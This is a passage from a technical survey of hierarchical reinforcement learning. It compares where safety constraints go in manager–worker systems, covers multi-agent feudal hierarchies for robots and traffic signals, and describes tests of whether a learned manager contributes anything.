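Suppose the manager sends a robot from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and a round hazard with a radius of 1.5 is centred on (5, 0). Both points are outside the hazard, so a check on subgoals passes. A worker that moves one unit per step in a straight line is inside the hazard at (4, 0), (5, 0) and (6, 0), for a safety cost of 3. A waypoint at (5, 3) would keep both legs of the path clear of the hazard, but nothing leads the manager to add it unless it evaluates the path as well as the endpoints.

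A robot can still collide if it strays from a clear straight line. *HiSaRL* (Xiong, Agarwal and Jagannathan, 2022) illustrates this with a robot that collides while carrying out a safe plan. Its worker has a learned function that is zero at the waypoint, positive elsewhere and meant to fall at every step. As long as it does fall, a robot that starts in a region where the function is below some value stays in that region, so it can't hit an obstacle if the region contains none. In 1,000 simulations of tasks such as changing lanes, a hierarchy with this protection had far fewer violations than the same kind of hierarchy without it.

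Limits on the worker have a different weakness, because small risks add up over an episode. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, a ten-step subgoal has only about a 1% chance of one. Over 3,000 steps, the length of an episode in Director's ant mazes, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a per-step risk of about one in 58,000. At a 0.1% risk per step, the expected number of violations is only 3, so the worker would easily satisfy a budget of 25.

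### Limiting the manager's choices

In Lu and colleagues' system, CoSHRL, only the manager enforces the cost limit. The worker learns to travel between nearby states and to predict the distribution of costs along the way, but it doesn't try to reduce them. The manager is a search algorithm that builds a tree of waypoints from the starting point. Before adding a leg, it combines the leg's predicted cost with those of the legs so far, and rejects the new leg if the total would exceed the limit. It would reject the straight leg in the example above if the limit were below 3.

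They chose this placement because a budget is hard to divide between levels. If a total budget of 10 is split evenly among five subgoals, each gets 2, which rules out a route with one unavoidable cost of 6 and four zero-cost legs. A manager that divided the budget better would need a worker that performs well under any limit it might receive, and Lu and colleagues argue that existing methods can't provide one. *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which plans waypoints using learned costs and also trains its worker under constraints, reports the related difficulty that a standard cost limit doesn't carry over directly to a worker whose goals change.

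In a maze with two hazards, CoSHRL reached the goal almost every time. With cost limits of 4, 7 and 10, it exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. Two flat agents trained under constraints almost never reached the goal. The researchers then made the cost of each step in a hazard random and set the limit at 10. This table compares three settings of α with SORB, a similar planner that ignores costs:

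| Planner | Runs that cost more than 10 | Average cost of the worst tenth | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, α = 0.9 | 16% | 14.7 | 47.8 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.5 | 11% | 13.2 | 48.6 |
| CoSHRL, α = 0.1 | 7% | 12.1 | 48.6 |
| SORB | 30.5% | 15.1 | 53.0 |

Stricter settings reduced violations and barely lengthened the path. But with α = 0.1, the worst tenth of runs had an average cost of 12.1, above the limit of 10. The manager relies on the worker's cost predictions to enforce the limit, and those were least accurate for rare, high-cost runs. Placing the limit on the manager does let the designer change it without retraining the worker.

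*Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) also plans its route before the worker acts. It builds a graph of typical states from recorded demonstrations, removes the unsafe ones and finds the shortest path through the rest. A second model then generates the movement between neighbouring states. The paper proves that generating a long route in segments gives a much tighter bound on the risk of a violation than generating it all at once. It also analyses a conflict between steering a path away from danger and ensuring that the robot can follow it.

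A manager that chooses among options can use a shield, a mechanism that blocks unsafe choices or makes them less likely. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that an option will finish without a violation. An option whose three steps have safety probabilities of 1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a safety probability of 0.81. The system learns these estimates from experience, much as Q-learning learns values, and multiplies the manager's preference for each option by that option's estimate. Suppose the manager would go up 60% of the time and left 40%, and the estimates are 0.1 for up and 0.9 for left. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the manager now goes up only 14% of the time.

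### Limiting the worker's actions

*Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), an early attempt to make options safe, makes the worker entirely responsible for safety. It adds a penalty for unpredictable results to option-critic, equal to ψ times the expected squared error in the value estimate. The penalty changes only the options' policies and not their stopping rule, because each option is supposed to be responsible for its own safety.

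They tested this in the four-room grid with a patch of slippery squares. Entering one gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averaged the same as an ordinary square. Agents trained with the penalty visited the slippery squares less often, and their returns varied less. The average scores on three Atari games show how sensitive the method is to ψ:

| ψ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
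| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

A little caution improved the best score in each game, although scores varied widely from one game to the next. Too much caution ruined performance in Q*bert. The method has no cost budget, and it penalizes unpredictability rather than harm. If a slippery square always gave −15, the agent would learn to predict it and the extra penalty would disappear, so only the ordinary reward would discourage the agent from stepping there.

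In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023) enforce an explicit cost limit through the subgoal reward at the lower levels. They report better returns and compliance than earlier constrained and hierarchical methods.

A designer can also correct the worker's actions directly. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, describes a safety layer that replaces each action with the closest one whose predicted cost is within a limit. For example, if the predicted cost of moving at speed a is 0.5 + 0.5a and the limit is 1, the layer reduces a chosen speed of 2 to 1.

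A control barrier function applies a similar correction using a model of how the robot moves. The designer defines a quantity b that is positive when the robot is safe, such as its distance from an obstacle minus a required gap. The worker may then reduce b only at a limited rate, for example 0.5b per second. With 4 metres to spare, the robot can approach at up to 2 metres per second, but with 1 metre to spare, it is limited to 0.5 metres per second, so it slows down before it reaches the required gap.

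Ahmad and colleagues built barrier functions into the workers that drive simulated cars through junctions and merging lanes, and penalised safety violations in the managers' reward. Their system achieved success and safety rates of at least 95%. They proved that a car that starts safe will stay safe if every action satisfies the barrier condition. The guarantee requires an accurate model of the car, and a car that can't brake hard enough may have no action that satisfies the condition.

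### Comparing the placements

Few studies change only where the safety constraints are placed and keep the rest of the system the same. The most direct comparison is in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026). Its system, ITES, adds safety constraints on both the manager and the worker to HRAC, which keeps subgoals within a few steps of the agent.

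ITES's manager uses a network that predicts whether a subgoal is in a safe place. With this network alone, the manager learned to pick safe places behind obstacles, so the worker had to find a long way round. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the total cost until the end of the episode, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. The worker uses a learned model of the environment to imagine up to k − 1 steps ahead, where k is the number of steps per subgoal, and training penalises the worker for unsafe imagined states.

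The researchers tested the manager's limits alone, the worker's limits alone and both together in a C-shaped ant maze, where each step too close to a wall adds 1 to the episode's cost. The manager's limits substantially reduced the cost per episode and the share of training steps that were unsafe. Adding the worker's limits improved safety further and made the cost less variable, because an ant with only the manager's limits could still come too close to a wall on its way to a safe subgoal. They plot these results as training curves and give no exact figures for the versions with limits at only one level.

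For the full system they give final figures. The budget was 25 in both of these tasks, and the other three agents are flat:

| Agent | Ant maze, success | Ant maze, cost | Pushing an object, success | Pushing an object, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITES | 88% | 15.2 | 42% | 12.8 |
| SafeDreamer | 0% | 13.0 | 0% | 6.7 |
| CUP | 0% | 6.8 | 1% | 46.1 |
| TD3-Lagrangian | 13% | 133.5 | 5% | 54.7 |

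In the maze, SafeDreamer and CUP kept their costs low mainly by standing still, so a low cost is informative only alongside the success rate. ITES's cost varied by 17.3 around its average of 15.2, so some of its five runs may have exceeded the budget even though the average was well below it.

Gorbov and colleagues also compared ITES with Safe HIRO, which has a safety layer on the worker and no check on subgoals. In a driving task, ITES earned a reward of 750 and Safe HIRO 216. Safe HIRO had the better safety score (−480 compared with −229, where lower is safer), but its training signal also included the distance to the walls. ITES never entered the danger zone, so it didn't need the extra margin.

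Ascari and colleagues compared a shield that judges whole options with one that judges single actions. In a small simulated town, a car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so braking could fail. A shield on single actions looks only one step ahead, which can be too late to prevent a violation. The option-level shield had 75% fewer violations when it learned its estimates during training, and 98% fewer when it had learned them beforehand.

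On a larger map, where the safe route was a long detour, the agent with the action-level shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. The agent with the option-level shield solved the task, with 83% fewer violations than an agent with the same options trained with a Lagrange multiplier. These results favour longer-range checks, but they don't isolate the effect of the shield's position, because the agent with the action-level shield had no options. It may have failed because it had to discover the detour one step at a time. The options were also fixed routes to the next junction, so the results don't show how well the shield would work with a worker that is still learning.

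### When the worker refuses a subgoal

A worker constrained not to cross a hazard may be unable to reach its subgoal. As with the earlier subgoal behind a wall, it may earn more subgoal reward by stopping at the edge than by taking a long detour. If the manager receives only the task reward and the final position, it can't distinguish a failure caused by the constraint from one caused by a lack of skill. HAC makes this harder by rewriting the record to show the edge of the hazard as the requested subgoal. Only the tests in which HAC penalises missed subgoals would reveal the problem.

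A direct way to make the manager account for safety overrides is to penalise it each time the safety mechanism intervenes. The survey *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a hierarchy whose manager learns to earn task reward while minimising interventions by the worker's safety layer.

In *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025) tested such a penalty on a robot that explores unknown areas. A learned policy picks a neighbouring square as the next waypoint. If moving there would cause a collision, a filter substitutes the safe move closest in direction, and the policy receives −1 even if the substitute leads to new territory. They trained policies on four versions of the reward, with and without this penalty, and tested them on 100 random maps. Policies trained with the penalty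 generally needed fewer overrides. The best one explored over 99% of the map within 1,000 steps, but it was also rewarded for finding new squares and approaching unexplored areas. With only the penalty and a reward for finishing, coverage stayed below 60%.

A strong penalty can also make the manager give up a useful route. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) analyses a version of a task that ends at the first override. If overrides carry a penalty and the agent always has an alternative, an optimal policy never triggers one. A filter that wrongly blocks the only route to the target would therefore teach the agent to abandon the target.

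*FAITH* (2026), by contrast, adds no penalty. Its task policy trains with the filter in place and learns from the results of the filtered actions. A manager trained this way would assign a low value to a blocked subgoal only if the block reduced the task reward. It could also learn to depend on the filter, for example by repeatedly setting subgoals beyond an obstacle while the filter steers the worker around it.

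If the worker's safety constraint is a penalty rather than a hard block, the manager might find subgoals that make violating it worthwhile. Suppose a worker has ten steps, moves up to one unit per step, and after each step loses points equal to its remaining distance from the subgoal. A hazard three steps wide lies directly ahead, with a penalty of 15 points per step. If the subgoal is 4 units away, the worker loses 40 points by standing still and 51 by crossing (6 for distance and 45 for the hazard), so it stays. If the subgoal is 10 units away, it loses 100 points by standing still and 90 by crossing (45 for distance and 45 for the hazard), so it crosses. A manager trained only on the task reward could learn to set the more distant subgoal. None of these studies reports such behaviour, but the possibility is a reason to include the penalty in the manager's objective too.

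Ahmad and colleagues give every skill a time limit, after which the manager chooses again. This prevents a single refusal from lasting forever, although the manager may choose the same skill again. Ascari and colleagues' shield provides no way out if every option is dangerous. It multiplies the manager's preferences by the safety estimates and rescales the results, so if every estimate is 0.1, the preferences don't change. A designer would need to add an option such as waiting.

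The worker can also misjudge what it can reach. Lu and colleagues found that their worker occasionally judged a reachable state to be unreachable, which could leave the manager with no path to the goal. They suggest letting the manager request more training for the worker when this happens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a manager may develop strange behavior to compensate for a worker that can't carry out the subgoals it is given, and recommends measuring the worker's success separately before attributing failures to the manager.

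## One manager directing several learning workers

Most of the hierarchies described so far have one worker acting at a time. When several workers act and learn at once, each worker's environment changes as the others learn. Suppose two robots share a narrow doorway, and the first learns to wait because the second always rushes through. If the second then learns to wait too, both stand still, even though the doorway hasn't changed.

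The system also has to work out how much each worker contributed to the team's result, a problem known as credit assignment. Suppose ten workers all receive the average of their individual scores. A worker that improves its score by 1 raises the average by only 0.1. If exploration makes each of the other nine scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the average varies by about 0.3 for reasons unrelated to that worker. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) notes that agents also have trouble distinguishing a teammate's exploration from random events in the environment.

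The manager, for its part, has to coordinate as well as instruct, because subgoals that make sense individually can conflict.

### Two workers and two targets

Suppose two workers must cover two targets, one on the left and one on the right. The task reward is 1 for each target covered. Each worker earns a subgoal reward of 1 for reaching the target the manager assigns it.

| Manager's assignment | What the workers do | Task reward | Subgoal reward, worker 1 | Subgoal reward, worker 2 |
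|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | Both obey | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Left and left | Both obey | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left and right | Worker 2 stays still | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the manager sends both workers left, they obey perfectly but leave a target uncovered. More training for the workers wouldn't help, since they already earn the maximum reward for obeying. The manager can correct the mistake because it receives the task reward, which is higher when it splits the workers up.

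With a shared team reward, each worker would instead receive the task reward, so both would get 1 whether the manager had duplicated an assignment or worker 2 had stayed still. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls it laziness when agents that behave badly collect reward for their teammates' good work.

Training on the shared reward can teach worker 2 to stay still, even though it could raise that reward to 2 by covering the right target. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), once one agent has learned something useful, the reward can discourage a second from exploring, because its exploration disrupts the first. Suppose worker 1 reliably covers the left target. When the untrained worker 2 moves, it reaches the right target 10% of the time and knocks worker 1 off the left one 30% of the time. Moving then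 gives an average shared reward of 1 + 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.8, compared with 1 for staying still. If worker 2 instead receives a subgoal reward for reaching the right target, it earns 0.1 on average for moving and nothing for staying still, so it keeps trying. That reward ignores the harm to worker 1, so the designer has to discourage collisions separately.

### Feudal Multi-agent Hierarchies

Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1992 paper, later extended its design to teams. In *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan and Dayan, 2019), only the manager receives the task reward. The manager sends each worker a message that selects the worker's reward function from a list written by the designer. In a room with three objects, for example, each of three messages could set the reward to the negative distance from a different object. A worker 2, 5 and 9 metres from the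 objects would then receive a reward of −2, −5 or −9, depending on the message.

A manager can help players coordinate. Consider a game in which two players choose between actions A and B, and each earns 1 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Players who choose at random match half the time. If one player becomes the manager and can reward the other for choosing A, the other will choose A, and the manager's best action is B. With N players, the manager needs to send N − 1 such reward messages.

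Ahilan and Dayan tested the system, FMH, in simple two-dimensional simulations against DDPG and MADDPG, two methods that use a shared reward. Each agent learns separately in DDPG, while in MADDPG each agent's value estimate also uses every other agent's observations and actions during training. FMH trains with DDPG and doesn't use this extra information.

**Finding landmarks.** A "speaker" sees which landmark each "listener" should go to, but it can't move or see the listeners. The listeners see the landmarks but don't know which one is theirs. In FMH, the speaker is the manager and the listeners are the workers. The table gives the average reward per episode at the end of training. The reward is higher (closer to zero) when listeners stay nearer their targets. The last column is for an agent that goes to the middle of the landmarks.

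| Listeners | Landmarks | FMH | MADDPG | DDPG | Go to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

MADDPG was slightly better on the two easiest versions. With three landmarks, it converged in 24,000 episodes, while FMH took 56,000. But FMH was far better with more landmarks or listeners. With ten listeners, both other methods did worse than going to the middle.

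Part of this advantage comes from the designer, who made FMH's messages refer to landmarks, whereas agents trained with the other methods have to invent a code. Ahilan and Dayan qualify their claim in the same way, saying that FMH does better "given an adequate set of subgoals". The listeners also don't need to coordinate, because each has its own target and doesn't obstruct the others.

A second task requires coordination. Three listeners have to cover three targets among six landmarks, and only the speaker can see which landmarks are decoys. The listeners are large and lose 1 point for each collision. After 150,000 training episodes, FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and agents trained with the other two methods collided over four times as often as those trained with FMH. The collision figures are hard to interpret because the shared-reward methods spread each penalty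 across the team, while FMH penalized only the workers that collided. Some of the improvement may come from that more precise penalty.

FMH also did better than both methods when the manager had to cover one of the targets itself. In another version, one listener was lighter and therefore faster than the others. When one target was far away and two were near, the manager sent the fast listener to the far target every time.

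To stabilize training, Ahilan and Dayan made the manager repeat each message for eight steps in a 25-step episode, because an untrained manager switches between subgoals too often for workers to reach any of them. In the version with 12 landmarks, FMH without repeats did about as well as MADDPG, and a single repeat improved FMH greatly. MADDPG gained nothing from repeated messages.

To reduce the non-stationarity described earlier, FMH also trained the workers for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn. During this period the manager sent messages more or less at random, so the workers practised every subgoal. This pretraining improved results, but FMH did better than the other methods even without it. The approach depends on a list of subgoals short enough for workers to practise them all.

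### How far the comparison with economics goes

Ahilan and Dayan describe the manager's job as a principal–agent problem, the economic term for a situation in which one party, the principal, relies on an agent whose interests or information differ from its own. For instance, an employer who can't watch a salesperson all day may pay a commission.

FMH fits this description in some ways. The manager influences its workers only through their rewards, and each side has information that the other lacks. In the collision task, the workers also incur a penalty that the manager doesn't.

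The comparison is weaker for the source of the conflict. A salesperson has interests before the employer offers any commission, whereas in FMH the designer gives workers different rewards because a narrow reward is easier to learn from. The manager also gives up nothing when it rewards a worker, and workers can't quit, bargain or withhold effort, so FMH leaves out much of what makes the economic problem hard. Ahilan and Dayan suggest further work on how a manager could allocate limited resources such as money, or give workers a reason to pass on information.

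*ARCANE* (2025) models a manager and workers acting for someone whose preferences are hidden. It notes that delegation would become an ordinary team game if every agent could observe and optimise the true objective. That would remove the conflict of interest, but problems of credit and coordination can remain. The two-target example still has both problems when it is a team game, with both workers receiving the task reward.

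A manager can also direct workers by restricting their choices, without changing their rewards. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022) adapts FMH so that the manager assigns each worker a zone and the worker can choose only locations inside it. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) similarly blocks traffic-light settings that don't fit a coordinator's plan. Workers can't disobey such restrictions, but the manager can still send too many of them to the same zone.

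### Managers, sub-managers and messages

In FMH, someone must write the list of reward functions. Marzi and colleagues, whose foraging test was described earlier, avoid this in HiMPo by basing rewards on the advantage of the level above, as HAAR did for a single worker. HiMPo can have a manager, several sub-managers and many workers.

Information first travels upwards. Each worker converts its observation into a vector and exchanges messages with nearby workers. Each sub-manager combines its workers' vectors, and the manager combines the sub-managers'. Goals then travel down as vectors with no preset meaning. A sub-manager sends goals every α steps and the manager every Kα steps. Rewards work as follows:

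- For each goal sent to a sub-manager, the manager receives the average task reward collected by that sub-manager's workers while the goal lasts.
- For each goal sent to a worker, the sub-manager receives the manager's advantage divided by K, plus the task reward that worker collects during the α steps.
- At each step, the worker receives the sub-manager's advantage divided by α.

Suppose K = 2 and α = 5, so the manager's goal lasts ten steps. A sub-manager's two workers collect 4 and 2 in that time, so the manager's reward is the average, 3. If the manager's value estimate falls from 10 to 9, its advantage is 3 + 9 − 10 = 2, ignoring discounting. The reward for each of the sub-manager's goals is half of this advantage plus the worker's own task reward. If the first worker collected 3 in the first five steps and the second collected nothing, the rewards for their goals are 3 + 1 = 4 and 0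 + 1 = 1. If the sub-manager's value estimate for each worker falls from 8 to 6 over those steps, its advantages are 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 and 1 + 6 − 8 = −1. Each advantage is divided by the five steps, so the workers receive 0.4 and −0.2 per step.

Marzi and colleagues prove that when any level maximises its own return, it also maximises the workers' task return. Their proof makes the same assumptions as HAAR's, including that the other levels stay fixed, and also assumes that all workers are identical. The proof evaluates each run as if workers kept their original sub-managers, even if they later move to others.

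In practice, all levels learn at once, which can keep them from coordinating. In the two-player game, if both players choose A, either could fix the problem by switching to B while the other stays put, but if both switch at the same time, they match again. The theorem shows that the rewards point in the right direction for each level separately, but not that joint training will find a good combination.

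**Results.** On the smallest map of the foraging task, every method in the main comparison could earn high returns. On the largest map, all five competing methods learned to consume resources for immediate reward, while HiMPo's workers kept delivering them to prolong the episode.

Marzi and colleagues also tested robots that earn reward for visiting new squares, with more reward in some areas than others. Each of four sub-managers directs the robots currently in its quarter of the map. These are average returns over six runs, with standard deviations:

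| Version | 3 robots | 5 robots | 7 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66 ± 4 | 102 ± 9 | 121 ± 16 |
| Robots keep their first sub-manager | 51 ± 8 | 80 ± 9 | 82 ± 9 |
| One manager, no sub-managers | 59 ± 9 | 78 ± 14 | 96 ± 7 |
| Sub-managers don't receive each worker's own task reward | 33 ± 6 | 52 ± 4 | 67 ± 7 |

The last version did worst, probably because a sub-manager then receives the same reward for every goal it sends during a period, so the reward doesn't show which goals helped. An extra level was useful only when its membership changed as the robots moved.

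HiMPo did less well in battles from the video game StarCraft, where two methods with no manager won more often. Every agent there receives the same reward, so the manager has to infer which goals helped which workers. Marzi and colleagues also hadn't tuned HiMPo for this game. The result fits a wider pattern described in *Avalon-M1* (2026). On an earlier set of StarCraft tests, agents that learned independently from the team reward alone matched methods designed to divide credit. Shared rewards can therefore lead to free-riding, but they don't always do so.

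### Traffic lights as workers

Traffic control is a natural test for these systems because each junction can be a worker. In a 2020 system called FMA2C, regional managers set goals for the junctions in their areas. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) compares FMA2C with other methods in simulations where incidents block some lanes. The table gives average travel times in seconds, without and with incidents. The greedy rule gives a green light to the signal phase with the most approaching vehicles.

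| Network | FMA2C | Independent Q-learners | Greedy rule | Fixed timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 16 junctions | 216 / 234 | 146 / 192 | 145 / 161 | 205 / 214 |
| Cologne, 3 junctions | 88 / 127 | 92 / 150 | 135 / 158 | 76 / 117 |
| Cologne, 8 junctions | 98 / 109 | 86 / 102 | 85 / 93 | 115 / 129 |
| Ingolstadt, 21 junctions | 253 / 282 | 243 / 263 | 302 / 334 | 295 / 309 |

Nguyen and colleagues call FMA2C the most robust method, partly because incidents often disrupted its training less. But the independent learners produced shorter travel times during incidents in three of these four networks, after 100 training episodes compared with FMA2C's 1,400. On the grid, FMA2C produced longer travel times than fixed timing.

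FMA2C did best when training continued after incidents began. In Ingolstadt, its travel time settled at about 303 seconds, shorter than the greedy rule's, while the independent learners' times fluctuated heavily. Without further training, the managers could make the system more vulnerable to incidents. In the eight-junction Cologne network, incidents made FMA2C's travel time almost three times as long as in training, while the independent learners' time rose by 78%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to small shifts in regional traffic that disrupted coordination between managers and workers. That explanation is plausible, but they measured traffic, not whether junctions still followed their managers' goals.

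Using several managers also requires coordinating them. *Feudal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Network Partition for Traffic Signal Control* (2022) does this by training them with a joint value function. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), every agent has its own subgoal planner, which uses information about nearby agents, so no single manager can make or prevent duplicate assignments.

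*HALO* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses one manager for as many as 2,668 junctions. The manager broadcasts the same guidance vector to all of them and sets targets for the whole network's queues and waiting times. It learns to forecast these quantities and sets each target slightly below the forecast. If it forecasts 500 metres of queues and the margin is 20 metres, the target is 480. If the queues then reach 490 metres, the total reward, which all the junctions share, includes a penalty for the extra 10.

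On a simulated Manhattan network, *HALO* reduced average travel times by 1.8% to 6.8% compared with the best alternative in each of three traffic patterns. On the smallest network, with eight junctions, several simpler methods were slightly better. The manager observes Manhattan as 60 regions, and reducing these to four made travel times 17% longer. To keep training stable, Zhu and colleagues updated the manager a tenth as often as the workers and prevented the workers' updates from changing its targets. They acknowledge that late or missing broadcasts could weaken coordination in a real city.

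*HALO*'s success is surprising given the credit problem, since one junction has almost no effect on a reward shared by 2,668. It probably succeeds partly because all the junctions use the same network, so every junction's experience trains a single policy and none can become lazy by learning a separate one. Sharing a network can't be the whole explanation, because the DDPG listeners in Ahilan and Dayan's experiments also shared one and still failed. Teams of language models have the same credit problem. *From Delegation to Coordination* points out that even a failed run can include useful reports from subagents.

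## Testing whether the manager contributes anything

A hierarchy can succeed even if its manager is useless. The worker may have learned the task from its own reward, or the second network may have helped only by making the system larger. Changing subgoals may have made the agent explore more without sending it anywhere useful. A designer can check these explanations one at a time, first by comparing whole systems and then by replacing the manager or the worker alone. Withdrawing the worker's task reward, as described earlier, is another check.

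### Compare with a flat agent

The flat agent should use the same learning algorithm as the hierarchy and as much data and computation, including any experience used to pretrain the worker. If the flat agent does as well, the task doesn't need a manager.

The student project on picking up a cube made this comparison with the same algorithm throughout. The flat agent almost always succeeded after about 200,000 steps, while the best hierarchy needed about 500,000. Peak reward was 0.82 for the flat agent and 0.71 for the hierarchy. The students point out that the task is short, has frequent rewards and is really a single stage, which leaves a manager little to divide up. Their result is a good reason not to use a manager for this task, but it is weak evidence about longer ones.

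A flat agent can also do worse for reasons unrelated to the manager. In *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making* (2025), the flat agent never reached its goal in a million training steps. But it also had to control steering and acceleration directly, and it lacked the hierarchy's safety shield. Any of these changes could explain the failure.

Model size is easier to match. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares planners on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A hierarchy with 94 million parameters succeeded 78% of the time on the easier version and 61% on the harder one. A flat model with 98 million parameters succeeded 35% and 15% of the time, which was worse than a flat model less than half its size. This rules out size as the explanation for the hierarchy's advantage, although planning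 at two levels may still take more computation per action.

When a hierarchical agent also gets extra rewards, their effect needs to be tested separately from that of the hierarchy. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) tested agents on tasks where it is hard to tell which decisions led to a result. Flat agents got stuck even with extra rewards for useful behaviour, and a hierarchical agent trained on the task reward alone did no better. The best agent had both the hierarchy and the extra rewards. Comparing it only with a flat agent trained on the task reward alone would not have shown that it needed both.

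### Give the flat agent better exploration

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, tested four possible benefits of a manager:

| Feature of the manager's decisions | Possible benefit for training | Possible benefit for exploration |
|---|---|---|
| They last several steps | Information about rewards reaches earlier decisions faster | The agent keeps to one course and covers more ground |
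| They refer to something meaningful, such as a position | Their value is easier to learn than the value of forces on joints | Trying random positions is more useful than trying random forces |

The experiments tested HIRO and other hierarchical agents on Ant Maze, Ant Push and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block. Flat agents made almost no progress on any of the four tasks, even when they learned from rewards summed over several steps.

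The researchers first varied how many steps each decision by HIRO's manager covered, separately for training and for collecting experience. In training, spans longer than one step mattered most in Ant Maze and Ant Push, but lengthening them further gave no consistent gain. When collecting experience, longer spans tended to help on every task except Ant Maze. Neither effect was large enough to explain the gap between HIRO and the flat agents.

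They then trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO. It chose joint forces directly, but 30% of its training data came from HIRO's experience. With rewards added up over three steps, it performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. A flat agent could therefore learn these tasks when HIRO did the exploring.

Finally, they replaced the manager with two simple exploration methods. In Explore & Exploit, one policy learns from the task reward and another learns to reach random positions. Every few steps the system picks which one acts, choosing the position-reaching policy 20% of the time. Switching Ensemble trains five policies on the task reward and switches between them at random. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short when the ant had to push a block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble fell short on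 Ant Push.

Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration, and that a flat agent could get the remaining training benefit from multi-step rewards. This is strong evidence that these tasks didn't need a learned manager, but weaker evidence against subgoals, because the second policy in Explore & Exploit is much like a worker with random subgoals. They limited their conclusions to these tasks and designs, and didn't test transfer to new tasks.

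### Does exploration explain everything?

Director's results partly address this. Plan2Explore, the flat agent with an exploration bonus, failed in the larger ant mazes and on the six-pad task, while Director solved both. Both agents weighted the bonus at a tenth of the task reward. However, Plan2Explore's bonus, unlike Director's, measures disagreement among several predictive models, so the agents differed in their bonus as well as in whether they had a hierarchy.

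In the ant maze, Director needed the bonus at the manager's level, while giving the worker a bonus hurt performance, which Hafner and colleagues attribute to chaotic leg movements. Director didn't need the bonus on standard tasks that require little long-term planning.

These results are compatible with the 2019 study. Plan2Explore can change course at every step, whereas the successful flat methods in 2019 kept one policy in control for several steps. Director's results show that such sustained exploration matters, but neither study tested Explore & Exploit in Director's mazes, so a worker with random subgoals might have solved them too.

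Agents that learn only from recorded data provide a cleaner test, because they can't explore. *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping* (Zhou and Kao, 2025) compared HIQL with flat policies in a large ant maze. HIQL succeeded about 90% of the time and a flat policy 16%. A flat policy whose actions were scored by progress towards a manager's subgoals reached 55%. Zhou and Kao attribute much of the remaining gap to the worker's training on nearby goals, because recordings contain many more good examples of reaching a nearby state than a distant one.

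They then trained a flat policy, called SAW, to imitate what a worker would do when heading for promising intermediate states in the recordings. Once trained, SAW needs neither a manager nor subgoals. These are average success rates:

| Task | Flat policy | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16% | 91% | 90% |
| Ant, giant maze | 0% | 65% | 73% |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0% | 12% | 35% |
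| Two cubes | 36% | 6% | 40% |
| Two cubes, from images | 10% | 39% | 40% |

Exploration can't explain HIQL's advantage in the mazes. But SAW's results show that subgoals can help during training even if the finished agent has no manager. With two cubes, HIQL did much worse than the flat policy except when both learned from images, so the type of task alone doesn't determine whether a hierarchy helps.

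### Replace the manager's subgoals

A designer can keep the trained worker and give it random subgoals or a fixed subgoal. If performance stays the same, the manager's choices aren't contributing to it. If performance falls, the worker is responding to its subgoals, but that doesn't prove the manager is useful. A worker that has learned to follow subgoals would fail when given random ones, even on a task it could have learned without a manager. Training a second worker with random subgoals from the start makes the comparison fairer.

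Comparing a manager with a fixed subgoal is uninformative if the manager makes only one decision per episode. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) reports 31 manager decisions per episode in an ant maze but only one in a cube task, and gives this as the reason most versions of its system performed alike on the cube task.

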